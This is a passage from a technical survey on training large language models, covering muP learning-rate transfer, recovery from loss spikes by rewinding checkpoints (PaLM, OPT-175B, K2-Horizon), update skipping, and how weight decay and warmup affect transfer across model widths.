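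Their explanation is that a layer's activations change both because its own weights are updated and because its input changes. The change caused by the input can hide a weight update of the wrong size. They therefore measured the weight updates directly, by spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector), and plain muP failed this stricter check.

For a key matrix with initial variance $1/n$, the spectral norm is about $1 + 1/\sqrt{r}$, and for an Adam update it is about $\eta n/\sqrt{r}$. Keeping the two in proportion, and matching the ordinary rule at $r = 1$, gives

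$$\eta_{\text{key, value}} = \frac{1+\sqrt{r}}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{m}$$

For Llama 3 8B, where four query heads share each key head, the key and value matrices would train at 1.5 times the rate of the other hidden weights. With this rule, the best rates for different numbers of key heads lay much closer together. Transfer also became noisier with fewer key heads, and Chickering and colleagues suggest that developers who depend on transfer may prefer to avoid grouped-query attention. Few will, because grouped-query attention saves so much memory. It is therefore safer to keep $r$ the same in the proxy and the target.

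### Who uses muP

The clearest public record of muP in use comes from Cerebras, whose researchers used it for Cerebras-GPT, a family of open models from 2023. They found evidence that the learning rate also transferred across batch and dataset sizes. According to EleutherAI's guide, which Cerebras co-wrote, they later tuned a training recipe on a 111-million-parameter model and transferred it to a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model performed about as well as 7-billion-parameter models of the time and took 3.3 times less compute to train. The recipe covered more than the learning rate, so muP accounts for only part of the improvement.

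Aleph Alpha has released its u-muP models. Chickering and colleagues cite published uses of muP on models of up to at least 13 billion parameters, which is small next to the largest open models. K2-Horizon's developers work at the same university as several of the GQA-muP researchers, but they set the learning rate of their 375-billion-parameter model with a fitted rule instead of muP.

There are only hints that closed models use muP. Blake and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report lists *Tensor Programs V* in its references but never cites it in the text. OpenAI certainly knew of the method, since the GPT-3 test ran on OpenAI's code. The published code for xAI's Grok contains multipliers that look like muP's. None of this shows how either company chose its learning rates.

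### What can go wrong in the code

Training software usually applies one learning rate to the whole model. muP requires the developer to sort the weights into groups, give each group its own rate, and change the initialization, the attention layers and the output. The package released with *Tensor Programs V* automates much of this, but it needs an extra model at the base width and then initializes the real one again. Blake and colleagues warn that this can interfere with other tools that transform the model, such as compilers. EleutherAI and Cerebras found it simpler to edit their existing code.

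The greater danger is a mistake that nobody notices, because a model with one wrong multiplier still trains and its loss may be only slightly too high. Even specialists make such mistakes. Other researchers found errors in the first version of *Don't be lazy*, both in its rules for Adam's $\epsilon$ and in its official code. The tables in *Tensor Programs V* correctly keep the embedding layer's Adam learning rate constant as width changes, but a passage in the appendix scales it in proportion to width.

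The $\epsilon$ rule is easy to overlook because this constant has no noticeable effect in small models. Under muP, gradients in the hidden layers shrink as one over the width. In a wide enough model they become smaller than a fixed $\epsilon$, which then dominates Adam's denominator and shrinks the updates. Dividing $\epsilon$ by $m$ prevents this, as does starting with a tiny value, such as the $10^{-16}$ used by Dey and colleagues.

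For a new architecture, someone has to derive muP's rules for every component that the existing tables leave out. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) addresses this problem for models that combine transformer layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing all its tokens. Until someone derives the rules for a new component, a developer can still use muP for the rest of the model, but has to sweep the learning rate at several widths to find out whether it transfers.

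## Recovering from loss spikes by rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

None of the methods for choosing a learning rate guarantees that a large run will stay stable. If the loss spikes and doesn't come back down, the developer can rewind to an earlier checkpoint.

The models in *K2-Horizon* show that a carefully chosen learning rate does not guarantee stable training. Four of the six shared one training recipe, and their learning rates came from the same fitted rule. The 7B and 32B models were also trained on the same batches in the same order. Yet the team rewound the 7B model by more than 250 steps 43 times, compared with 13 times for the 32B model and once for the 3.7B model. Nothing obvious in the recipe predicted that the 7B model would need so many rewinds.

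The alternative to rewinding is to restart training from the beginning, which wastes a lot of compute late in a run. The 375B model, the largest of the six, had serious problems after about 6.7 trillion tokens. Restarting would have discarded all of them, while the rewind that got training past that point discarded about 119 billion, less than 2%. A new run at the same learning rate could also have spiked somewhere else, and a lower rate would have slowed the whole run to avoid problems in a few short stretches.

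### How a rewind works

The developer first has to notice the spike. Training software logs the loss at every step, and a monitoring program can compare each loss with a fixed limit or with recent values.

The K2-Horizon team tested whether the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, could give an earlier warning of spikes on the 375B model. It carried a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, where an increase of one standard deviation (on a log scale) nearly doubled the odds of a spike. Values from 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The team doesn't treat the late rise as a warning because it may already be part of the spike.

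Many spikes fade within a few steps, and rewinding for each of them would waste more training than it saved. Rewinding makes more sense when the loss stays high for many steps or settles above its earlier trend.

The developer then chooses a checkpoint to restart from. Using the latest one before the spike loses the least training, but its weights may already be in a state that leads to another spike. Using an older one loses more training but gives the run a better chance of avoiding another spike.

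Rewinding requires restoring the weights, Adam's two running averages, the step count that sets the learning rate, and the position in the training data. Without the saved averages, Adam would restart them from zero, and its first update would move nearly every weight by the full learning rate. The 375B model's second training phase, however, started from the weights alone, because the team changed the data and discarded the optimizer state. They brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps to help the model stabilize on the new data.

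Finally, the developer has to decide what the resumed run should do differently:

| Choice | Why it may work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the same batches | Tiny numerical differences, or an earlier starting point, can lead past the spike | The spike may return at the same step |
| Skip the batches around the spike | The weights never meet the data that set it off | The model misses some of its training text |
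| Lower the learning rate | Each update changes the weights less | The model may learn more slowly from then on |

### PaLM and OPT-175B

Two reports from 2022 made rewinding widely known. *PaLM* (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's 540-billion-parameter model, whose loss spiked about 20 times during training. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data around it, and training continued past that point. The team also tested whether the data itself was at fault. Twenty such rewinds discard about 2,000 steps, plus any that ran between each spike and the rewind.

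At Meta, Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on lowering the learning rate when they restarted OPT-175B after a divergence. The actual schedule therefore departed from the linear decay they had planned, and the changes clearly affected the validation results.

OPT-175B kept its weights as 16-bit numbers, a format in which very small gradients become zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a scale factor before the backward pass and later divides the gradients by the same factor. It lowers the factor whenever a gradient overflows. Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergence tended to occur when this factor dropped to zero and the final layer's activations jumped in size. They therefore looked for restart checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit.

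They tried several other fixes during the run. Limiting the gradient norm to 0.3 instead of 1.0 helped early in training. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent made progress stall, so they switched back. Resetting the scale factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. Switching to a newer version of Megatron, the training software, reduced the pressure on the activations and made training faster. Because they made so many changes to a single run, no one can tell how much the lower learning rates helped on their own.

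### K2-Horizon's monitor

*K2-Horizon* documents recovery in far more detail. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or every 8.4 billion tokens for the 375B model. Every 30 minutes, a monitor read the losses from the last 35 minutes and applied two tests:

| Test | Consecutive steps | Every loss above | Highest loss above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Notify the team |
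| Restart | 10 | 0.97 | 1.2 | Resume from the last checkpoint at or before the first flagged step |

Isolated noisy steps don't trigger a restart, because all ten losses have to be high. Small rises don't trigger one either, because one loss has to exceed 1.2.

The team notes that these limits need retuning whenever the range of losses shifts. Over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase, the loss averaged 0.88, below 0.97. The second phase used different data, and its loss was still about 1.01 after 50,000 steps and 0.98 at the end, so ordinary training in that phase would have met the 0.97 condition without a spike.

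To compare spikes across models, the team used a different measure, which adapts to each run:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the median loss over a window of recent steps covering 1% of the run. $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of the losses in that window from the running median. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. Medians work well here because a few extreme losses barely change them. A spike begins when $z$ exceeds 5 and ends when $z$ has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

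In one example from the first phase, the loss jumped from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. The jump had a $z$ of about 15, so the usual fluctuation was about $0.18/15 = 0.012$. Any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike, but the threshold for an automatic restart was much higher, at 1.2.

A wider spike began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still above its baseline at step 84,547, where that attempt ended. The run resumed from step 82,001, and the spike did not recur over the same steps. Rewinding discarded about 2,500 steps, or 85 billion tokens.

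The team distinguishes restarts, which resume from the latest checkpoint, from rollbacks, which go back more than 250 steps. Restarts were the standard response. The table shows the rollbacks for all six models, along with the spikes on the path that led to the final model and those on branches that the team discarded:

| Model | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) | Share of the whole run |
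|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 | 1.0% |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 | 0.04% |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 | 2.0% |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 | 0.2% |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 | 0.2% |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 | 0.9% |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 | 0.8% |

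Most spikes did not lead to a rollback. The 3.7B model had 225 spikes on its final path and only one rollback. In the 375B model's run, 154 spikes remained after rollbacks, and half of those in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. That run had 40 rollbacks, 35 of which followed a spike.

If a run spikes, resumes and spikes again at the same step, both spikes count toward the number discarded. Some of the 184 discarded spikes in the first phase came from repeated attempts to get past the same few steps, so there were fewer than 184 separate problems.

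### When the replay spikes again

The longest recovery effort began near step 199,555 of the first phase, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. In one, the loss climbed above 9 at step 199,540.

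The attempts failed in nearly the same way because they started from the same weights and optimizer state. The run passed the difficult steps without a spike only after a deeper rollback, to step 196,000. Four later attempts that resumed at step 199,500 also avoided the spike.

But new spikes soon appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, then again near 200,520. More than forty restarts from step 200,500 failed to get past the last spike. Rolling back further, to step 200,000, worked.

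If each of the forty attempts ran for about 20 steps, they used roughly 27 billion tokens in total. The rollback that ended the problem discarded only about 17 billion. Rolling back further after the first few failures would have used less compute, even without counting the time lost to relaunching.

The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitor can resume from the same checkpoint. Repeated failures at one step are meant to draw an engineer's attention to the checkpoint, and the engineer then decides how far to go back. The monitor could instead double the rewind distance automatically after each failure. Starting from 250 steps, the fifth rewind would go back 4,000 steps, nearly as far as the deepest rollback the 375B model needed.

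### What recovery costs

The deepest rollback of the 375B model discarded

$$4{,}217 \times 33.55\ \text{million} \approx 141\ \text{billion tokens}$$

which is just under 1% of the 15.1 trillion in the full run. With 23.6 billion active parameters, that is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

Two published figures give rough estimates of what the discarded steps cost. At Allen-Zhu's training cost, used earlier to price sweeps, they would have cost about $40,000. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Ling-Plus, the larger of the Chinese company Ant Group's Ling models, with 28.8 billion active parameters, cost about 6.35 million yuan per trillion tokens on high-end processors. At the same cost per operation, and with about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the discarded steps would have cost about $100,000. By the same two estimates, a complete new run would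 cost between $4.5 million and $11 million.

The deepest rollback is only one of 40, however, and K2-Horizon gives no total for the discarded steps. The published figures do set limits. Every rollback went back more than 250 steps, and the deepest in each phase went back 4,217 and 3,761. Together, the 40 must have discarded at least

$$38 \times 250 + 4{,}217 + 3{,}761 \approx 17{,}500\ \text{steps}$$

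or almost 4% of the run. If every rollback had been as deep as the deepest in its phase, the total would have been about 164,000 steps, or 36%, but that is very unlikely. Restarts come on top of this. Each discards at most 250 steps, and K2-Horizon doesn't total them for pre-training.

Processors also sit idle while a run reloads, and the work they do between the start of a spike and its detection is wasted. A check every 30 minutes finds a spike after 15 minutes on average. If forty failures had each gone undetected until such a check, the whole cluster would have lost about ten hours, not counting reloading time.

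*opt 175b*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, estimates that the OPT-175B training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. Loss divergence caused only part of the downtime. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by Meta's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The team also replaced more than 100 machines.

Hardware fails so often that a large run needs checkpoints and a way to relaunch quickly even if its loss never spikes. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 60 machines with eight processors each. A single failed processor stopped the whole job, and hardware problems occurred almost every week. The team kept four spare machines, swapped one in after each failure and resumed from the latest checkpoint. Since a large run needs much of this equipment and software anyway, only part of the cost of recovering from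 spikes is extra.

Frequent checkpoints take a lot of storage. If a checkpoint uses four bytes for each weight and four for each of Adam's two averages, one copy of the 375B model takes about 4.5 terabytes. Saving one every 250 steps produces 1,800 copies, or more than 8 petabytes. The K2-Horizon team deleted most older checkpoints and usually kept one every 5,000 steps. At 4.5 terabytes each, those would still total about 400 terabytes. A team also can't delete recent copies too soon, because a rewind of 4,217 steps goes back past 16 newer checkpoints.

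Watching the run also takes people's time. Meta published its OPT-175B logbook. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on the fast.ai forum, describes it as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. Most of K2-Horizon's restarts needed no such attention, but engineers still had to decide on the deeper rollbacks. The K2-Horizon paper doesn't total their hours or the processors' idle time, but it comes with the complete training logs, from which others could calculate the number of discarded steps.

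### Skipping a single update

Skipping the weight update for a suspicious batch takes less compute than rewinding to a checkpoint. The software computes the loss for each batch before it updates the weights, so it can cancel the update if the loss is abnormally high.

Zeng and colleagues used this method for the Ling models. They distinguish narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push test scores close to random guessing. When a wide spike begins, the software skips the update, saves the batch and mixes its data into later batches at random. If the loss spikes again on the retry, the software lowers the learning rate for that step only.

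Skipping an update can save a great deal of computation because the run doesn't have to stop, reload or repeat any other steps. A full-size Ling-Plus batch contained about 37 million tokens, so one skipped update wasted roughly $30 of computation at the price above. The model still sees the skipped text later.

Skipping an update can't undo earlier ones, though. The loss on a new batch depends on weights shaped by many previous batches. If earlier updates have already made the model unstable, cancelling the current one won't fix it. Earlier updates may have caused the problem near step 199,540 of the 375B run, since it went away only when training restarted from thousands of steps earlier.

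The evidence for skipping is also weaker than that for rewinding. Zeng and colleagues show a smoother loss curve with skipping than without it, and report no divergence or wide spikes in their final set-up, a model of nearly 300 billion parameters. But they combined skipping with extra normalization in the output layer and with penalties that keep the mixture-of-experts layers balanced. They don't report how many updates they skipped or how much each measure contributed.

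### Judging recovery against a predicted loss curve

After a spike, the loss may return to a steady decline but stay slightly higher than it would have been without the spike. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at Cerebras point out in *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) that people still have to judge whether the run has recovered. They propose comparing its loss curve with that of a smaller model.

Losses from models of different sizes aren't directly comparable, so they divide each curve by its final value:

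$$\ell(\hat t) = \frac{L(\hat t\,T)}{L(T)}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of steps, $\hat t$ is the fraction of training completed and $L$ is the loss. They found that the divided curves of different models can nearly coincide, or "collapse" onto one curve. For this to happen, the models must use muP or an extension such as CompleteP, and must share the learning rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and the AdamW timescale $1/(\eta\lambda T)$. The K2-Horizon team tracked the same timescale when it set weight decay.

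The final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, so Bergsma and colleagues estimate it by choosing the value that best aligns the run with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. Suppose the smallest model's loss at the halfway point was 1.10 times its final value, and the large model's loss at that point is 2.42. The large model should then end at about 2.20. If the smallest model's ratio at 70% of training was 1.06, the large model's loss should be about 2.33 at that point. A loss of 2.36 there after a spike would suggest that the run has not fully recovered, even if the loss is falling smoothly.

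The method proved useful on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The smoothed loss rose clearly only after 90% of training, but comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had begun to drift at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of processors. Through further tests, the team traced the drift to a numerical error in the code that computes the loss, which occurred only when the software split batches into pieces of certain sizes. They fixed the code and restarted from before the drift, and the new run followed the predicted curve closely.

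Without the comparison, the obvious restart point would have been just before the visible rise, but by then the error had already affected almost a third of the run. The correct restart meant repeating about 40% of training, far more than any of the K2-Horizon rollbacks. An earlier alarm would have avoided most of that repetition.

A reference curve takes little compute to produce if it comes from a much smaller model. At the same number of tokens per parameter, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a hundredth of the compute. The 500-million-parameter reference here took about 8% as much compute as the model it was compared with.

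Some gaps between the curves are harmless. Bergsma and colleagues saw small differences early in training when warmup took up different fractions of the run. In their longest runs, the larger models' training loss fell below the reference curve near the end, but their loss on other text still followed the prediction. Their models had at most 3.9 billion parameters.

K2-Horizon offers some support at a larger scale. Its four models that shared a recipe, from 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, followed nearly the same curve after a similar adjustment. However, the team compared these curves after training, and its monitor didn't use them. Such a comparison would have been harder for the 375B run because the data changed halfway through, and any reference model would have needed the same change at the same point. Also, the case that Bergsma and colleagues describe was a slow drift caused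 by a software error. The method should work after a loss spike too, but they don't report a test of that.

### Risks

Recovery can fail. *Memory^3* (2024), which describes a 2.4-billion-parameter model, reports repeated restarts at smaller and smaller learning rates until lowering the rate no longer prevented divergence. A later training stage that started from a checkpoint just before the breakdown also failed, possibly because the weights were already in poor condition when that checkpoint was saved, even though the loss still looked normal.

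A checkpoint can be unsound even when the training loss is normal. During a later training stage of K2-Horizon's 3.7B model, scores on a general knowledge test fell by about 28 percentage points and scores on a mathematics test by about 15, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested, but a team that rewound to the one with the low scores would have resumed from a temporarily worse model. Running a few short tests before choosing a restart point would reduce this risk.

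Skipping data can skew the mix of text a model trains on. A few hundred batches are a tiny part of a long run, but if a certain kind of text, such as long tables or computer code, often precedes spikes, repeated skipping will remove more of that kind than of any other. Skipping also makes models harder to compare. Two pairs of K2-Horizon models trained on identical batches at every step so that researchers could study the effect of model size and design. Skipping batches for only one model of a pair would have broken that match. The Ling team put skipped data back later, which keeps the text but changes the order in which the model sees it.

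Lowering the learning rate also has side effects. With PyTorch's AdamW, halving the rate doubles the AdamW timescale, so the run no longer meets the conditions under which its loss should follow the reference curve. This makes it harder to judge whether the recovery worked. If the lower rate stays in place after the difficult stretch, the model may also learn more slowly than necessary.

Keeping the original rate can be a mistake too. Rewinding shows only that training can continue, not that the rate is the best one. If the rate is too high, a team may recover from repeated spikes and still end with a worse model than a lower rate would have given. A rate can also be too high without making a rewind necessary. A team that only reacts to spikes would then have no reason to run sweeps like those that led Bjorck and colleagues to conclude that Llama 1's rate was too high.

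## Why the learning rate transfers under muP

muP is meant to let a learning rate tuned at one width work at others. It does in many experiments, but researchers disagree about why. According to muP's derivation, the rate transfers because each layer's output changes by the same amount per step at every width. Several newer studies attribute the transfer to side effects of muP's rules instead, such as faster learning in the embedding layer or a gentler start to training. Developers could get these effects without the rest of muP.

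The theory doesn't fully explain why the learning rate transfers. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* covers only linear networks trained with plain gradient descent. The best rate may also converge too slowly, as models get wider, for transfer to be useful. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, trained two-layer networks on artificial data under muP. The best rate looked stable up to a width of about 8,000 and then shifted abruptly, so a sweep on a narrower network would have given the wrong rate for wider ones. Fast transfer must therefore depend on something in the data, architecture or optimizer that muP's theory leaves out.

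### Per-layer rates without muP

*Tensor Programs V* presented muP as the only parametrization that allows transfer across width. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind by giving other parametrizations separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden and output layers too. They trained tens of thousands of transformers with up to 26.8 billion parameters, using four parametrizations, three optimizers and 14 widths from 128 to 16,384. The main runs lasted 50,000 steps and used no weight decay.

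For the standard parametrization with Adam, they kept the embedding rate constant and made the hidden and output rates proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the width. They also tuned a constant multiplier for each type of layer at width 1,024 and reused it at every other width. The best base rate then hardly changed with width, falling by about 13% under the standard parametrization and 15% under muP when the width increased 16-fold.

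The table shows the lowest losses for the largest models trained with Adam:

| Learning rates | Standard parametrization | muP |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all layers | 2.625 | 2.727 |
| Separate rates for each type of layer | 2.576 | 2.646 |
| Separate rates with tuned constants | 2.572 | 2.599 |

muP wins only if its best result (2.599) is set against the standard parametrization with a single rate (2.625). Everett and colleagues argue that the GPT-3 test in *Tensor Programs V* made roughly this comparison, since only the muP model had per-layer rates and tuned multipliers. With equal treatment, the standard parametrization did better. Its 15.3-billion-parameter model even beat the 26.8-billion-parameter model with muP.

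Like muP, though, this version of the standard parametrization keeps the embedding rate constant and divides the hidden rate by width. In these experiments the two differed only in the output weights, which start smaller under muP. muP's derivation makes them smaller because it assumes that they line up with later changes in the activations they receive. Everett and colleagues dropped that assumption and the rate still transferred, so the smaller starting weights seem unnecessary for transfer.

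They also measured how closely weights and activations align, on a scale where 0.5 is no alignment and 1 is full alignment. The feed-forward layers never exceeded 0.8. A hidden learning rate proportional to $1/n$ still transferred well, although the theory gives $1/n$ for full alignment and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for none, so partial alignment might be expected to favor a rule in between. With $1/\sqrt{n}$, the final losses were often slightly lower, but the best base rate fell steadily as width grew.

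*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that an intermediate rule transfers across width in a different architecture, which keeps its weight vectors at unit length. The rule assumes alignment halfway between the two extremes, which makes the hidden learning rate proportional to $n^{-3/4}$.

### How alignment changes during training

Kosson and colleagues measured alignment separately for the weights and for each update. Take a layer with weights $W$ that turns a batch of inputs $X$ into outputs $Y = WX$. If one step changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the update alignment is

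$$\alpha_{\Delta W} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W X\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert\,\lVert X\rVert}$$

where the double bars denote the overall size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The value is 1 if the update points in exactly the same direction as the inputs, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated and the layer is wide. The weight alignment $\alpha_W$ has the same formula with $W$ in place of $\Delta W$. Dividing one by the other gives the alignment ratio, which connects the change in the weights to the change in the output:

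$$\frac{\lVert\Delta Y\rVert}{\lVert Y\rVert} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

The last fraction is the effective learning rate, the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. To keep the relative change in the output the same at every width, the effective learning rate has to cancel any growth in the alignment ratio.

At the start of training, the weights are random and unrelated to the inputs, so $\alpha_W$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. muP assumes that updates are fully aligned with the inputs, which makes $\alpha_{\Delta W}$ about 1 at any width. The ratio $\alpha_{\Delta W}/\alpha_W$ therefore grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and the effective learning rate has to fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Since the initial weights also shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, this gives muP's usual rule of dividing the hidden learning rate by width.

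On this reasoning, the ratio should be about 11 at width 128 and 45 at width 2,048. Kosson and colleagues trained Llama-style models of these widths on 21 billion tokens each. The ratio depended on width at first, as predicted, but soon fell to about 1. Halfway through training, it was close to 1 in every layer at both widths. From then on, the effective learning rate should have been the same at both widths, whereas under muP's reasoning it would still have been four times smaller in the wider model.

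They trace the change to batch size. Each token's own contribution to the update lines up perfectly with that token's input. Contributions from other tokens line up with it only by chance, so each has a much weaker effect, but a batch contained about a million tokens and together they dominated. For a simplified model of one neuron, the update alignment is roughly

$$\alpha_{\Delta W} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{B} + \frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi}}$$

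where $B$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $\varphi$ measures how far the gradients from different tokens agree. With a million tokens and $\varphi = 0.1$, the result is 0.31 at width 128 and 0.30 at width 2,048, so width hardly matters. With $\varphi = 0$, it is 0.088 and 0.022, a fourfold difference. Gradients agree strongly early in training and less later on. The update alignment then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, just as the weight alignment does, and the ratio stops depending on width.

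Kosson and colleagues mention a 2025 study that considered alignment as the reason models tolerate higher learning rates than muP prescribes, but credited the loss function instead. That study measured the total change in the weights since the start of training, whereas Kosson and colleagues measured single updates, which may explain why they disagree.

### How weight decay overrides muP's scaling

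muP divides the learning rate by width, which ought to do harm if wide models should not have a smaller effective learning rate for most of training. Kosson and colleagues found that the right kind of weight decay cancels this reduction.

Let $\rho$ be the typical size of the weights in a matrix. At each step, weight decay multiplies $\rho$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, and Adam adds an update with a typical size of about $\eta$. If the update is at right angles to the weights, the squares of the two lengths add up:

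$$\rho_{t+1}^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\rho_t^2 + \eta^2$$

The weights stop growing or shrinking when $\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t$, which gives

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\eta^2}{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^2} \approx \frac{\eta}{2\lambda}$$

The effective learning rate is the size of the update divided by the size of the weights, so it settles at

$$\frac{\eta}{\rho} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

The initial weights no longer matter, and only the product of the learning rate and weight decay does. This calculation is simplified and assumes a constant learning rate. In real runs, successive updates are correlated, and the weights settled sooner than the calculation predicts.

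With PyTorch's AdamW and a fixed $\lambda$, muP divides the product $\eta\lambda$ by the width multiplier $m$, so the effective learning rate settles at a value $\sqrt{m}$ times smaller. Independent weight decay leaves the product unchanged. The table applies the formulas to a model of width 128 and one 16 times as wide:

| | Width 128 | Width 2,048, $\lambda$ fixed | Width 2,048, $\lambda$ times $\sqrt{m}$ | Width 2,048, independent ($\lambda$ times $m$) |
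|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden learning rate | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Weight decay $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Effective learning rate with the initial weights | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Effective learning rate after settling | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With independent weight decay, a wide model starts with a lower effective learning rate than a narrow one, as muP prescribes, and then catches up. In the sweeps by Kosson and colleagues, the best base rate with independent weight decay was 0.008 at four of five widths and 0.016 at the other. With a fixed $\lambda$, the best base rate rose from 0.008 at width 128 to 0.064 at width 2,048.

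At the largest width, however, the lowest losses were almost identical, at 2.801 with independent weight decay and 2.798 with a fixed $\lambda$. Independent weight decay made the best learning rate predictable from a small model, but it did not lower the loss.

In a further experiment, Kosson and colleagues removed the effect of weight decay by resetting the weights to their original size after every step, so that the learning rate set the effective learning rate directly. The best rate fell with width about as muP predicts in runs of 100 steps, but hardly changed with width in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps. muP's reasoning seems to hold only at the start of training.

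The middle rule in the table comes from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*. They also think that muP's derivation describes only early training, but they tried to keep a different quantity constant, the factor by which each layer enlarges its input. They found that the largest stretching factors of the trained matrices grew as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}\cdot n^{0.75}$. With $\eta$ proportional to $1/n$, these factors stay constant if $\lambda$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Under this rule, both the best learning rate and the best weight decay transferred between widths of 256 and 2,048.

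At 16 times the width, the two rules differ by a factor of four in $\lambda$, yet both groups report good transfer over a similar range of widths. Small sweeps may not distinguish the two rules. Fan and colleagues found that many combinations of learning rate and weight decay gave nearly the same final loss, provided that one went down as the other went up.

Rates can also transfer reasonably well without any weight decay, as in the main experiments by Everett and colleagues. In that case the weights keep growing, and after $t$ steps the effective learning rate is about

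$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho_0^2/\eta^2 + t}}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the initial size of the weights. Once $t$ is large, $\eta$ hardly matters, so muP's division by width loses its effect here too. When Kosson and colleagues left out weight decay, the best base rate rose from 0.016 at width 128 to 0.064 at width 512, then stayed there up to width 2,048.

### Replacing muP with a stronger warmup

muP with independent weight decay thus makes the first steps smaller in wide models and has little effect on the effective learning rate later. This resembles an extra warmup. If it is muP's main benefit, a suitable warmup schedule should make the division by width unnecessary. Kosson and colleagues tried several schedules:

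| Set-up | Best rate, width 128 | Best rate, width 512 | Best rate, width 2,048 | Loss, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP, linear warmup over 10% of the run | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.792 |
| No muP, linear warmup over 10% | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.785 |
| No muP, linear warmup over 50% | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2.808 |
| No muP, 10% linear plus exponential warmup over 50% | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.808 |
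| No muP, 10% linear plus warmup calculated from the weight decay | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.800 |

The rates for muP are base rates, before division by width. Both added warmups start at $1/m$ of the usual rate and rise slowly at first, and both restored transfer. A longer linear warmup did not restore transfer, perhaps because it rises too quickly while the alignment ratio is still high. The replacements were slightly less stable than muP at high learning rates and can need their own tuning.

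The second row, with no muP and an ordinary warmup, is the most surprising. Its best rate only halved as width increased 16-fold, and its loss was the lowest in the table, though the differences are small. The hidden layers of the widest model trained at a learning rate of 0.004 in that run and 0.0005 under muP, yet the final losses differed by just 0.007. The products of learning rate and weight decay, 0.0004 and 0.0008, were much closer together than the rates.

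### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli looked for the cause of transfer in the differences between the standard parametrization and muP. They identified four and trained models with all 16 combinations:

| Setting | Standard parametrization | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | $\eta/n$ | $\eta$ |
| Learning rate of normalization layers | $\eta/n$ | $\eta$ |
| Initial variance of the output weights | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ |
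| Multiplier for attention scores | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | $1/d$ |

Their standard parametrization already divides every learning rate by width, so all 16 combinations follow muP's rule for hidden weights. The experiment therefore can't show how much that rule contributes.

They judged transfer by three measures. The predictability error is the average squared distance between the measured losses and a smooth formula fitted across all widths and learning rates. The robustness exponent shows whether an error in predicting the best rate does relatively more or less harm as models get wider, and a negative value means less harm. The asymptotic loss gap estimates how much higher a parametrization's loss would be than that of the best one tested if width grew without limit.

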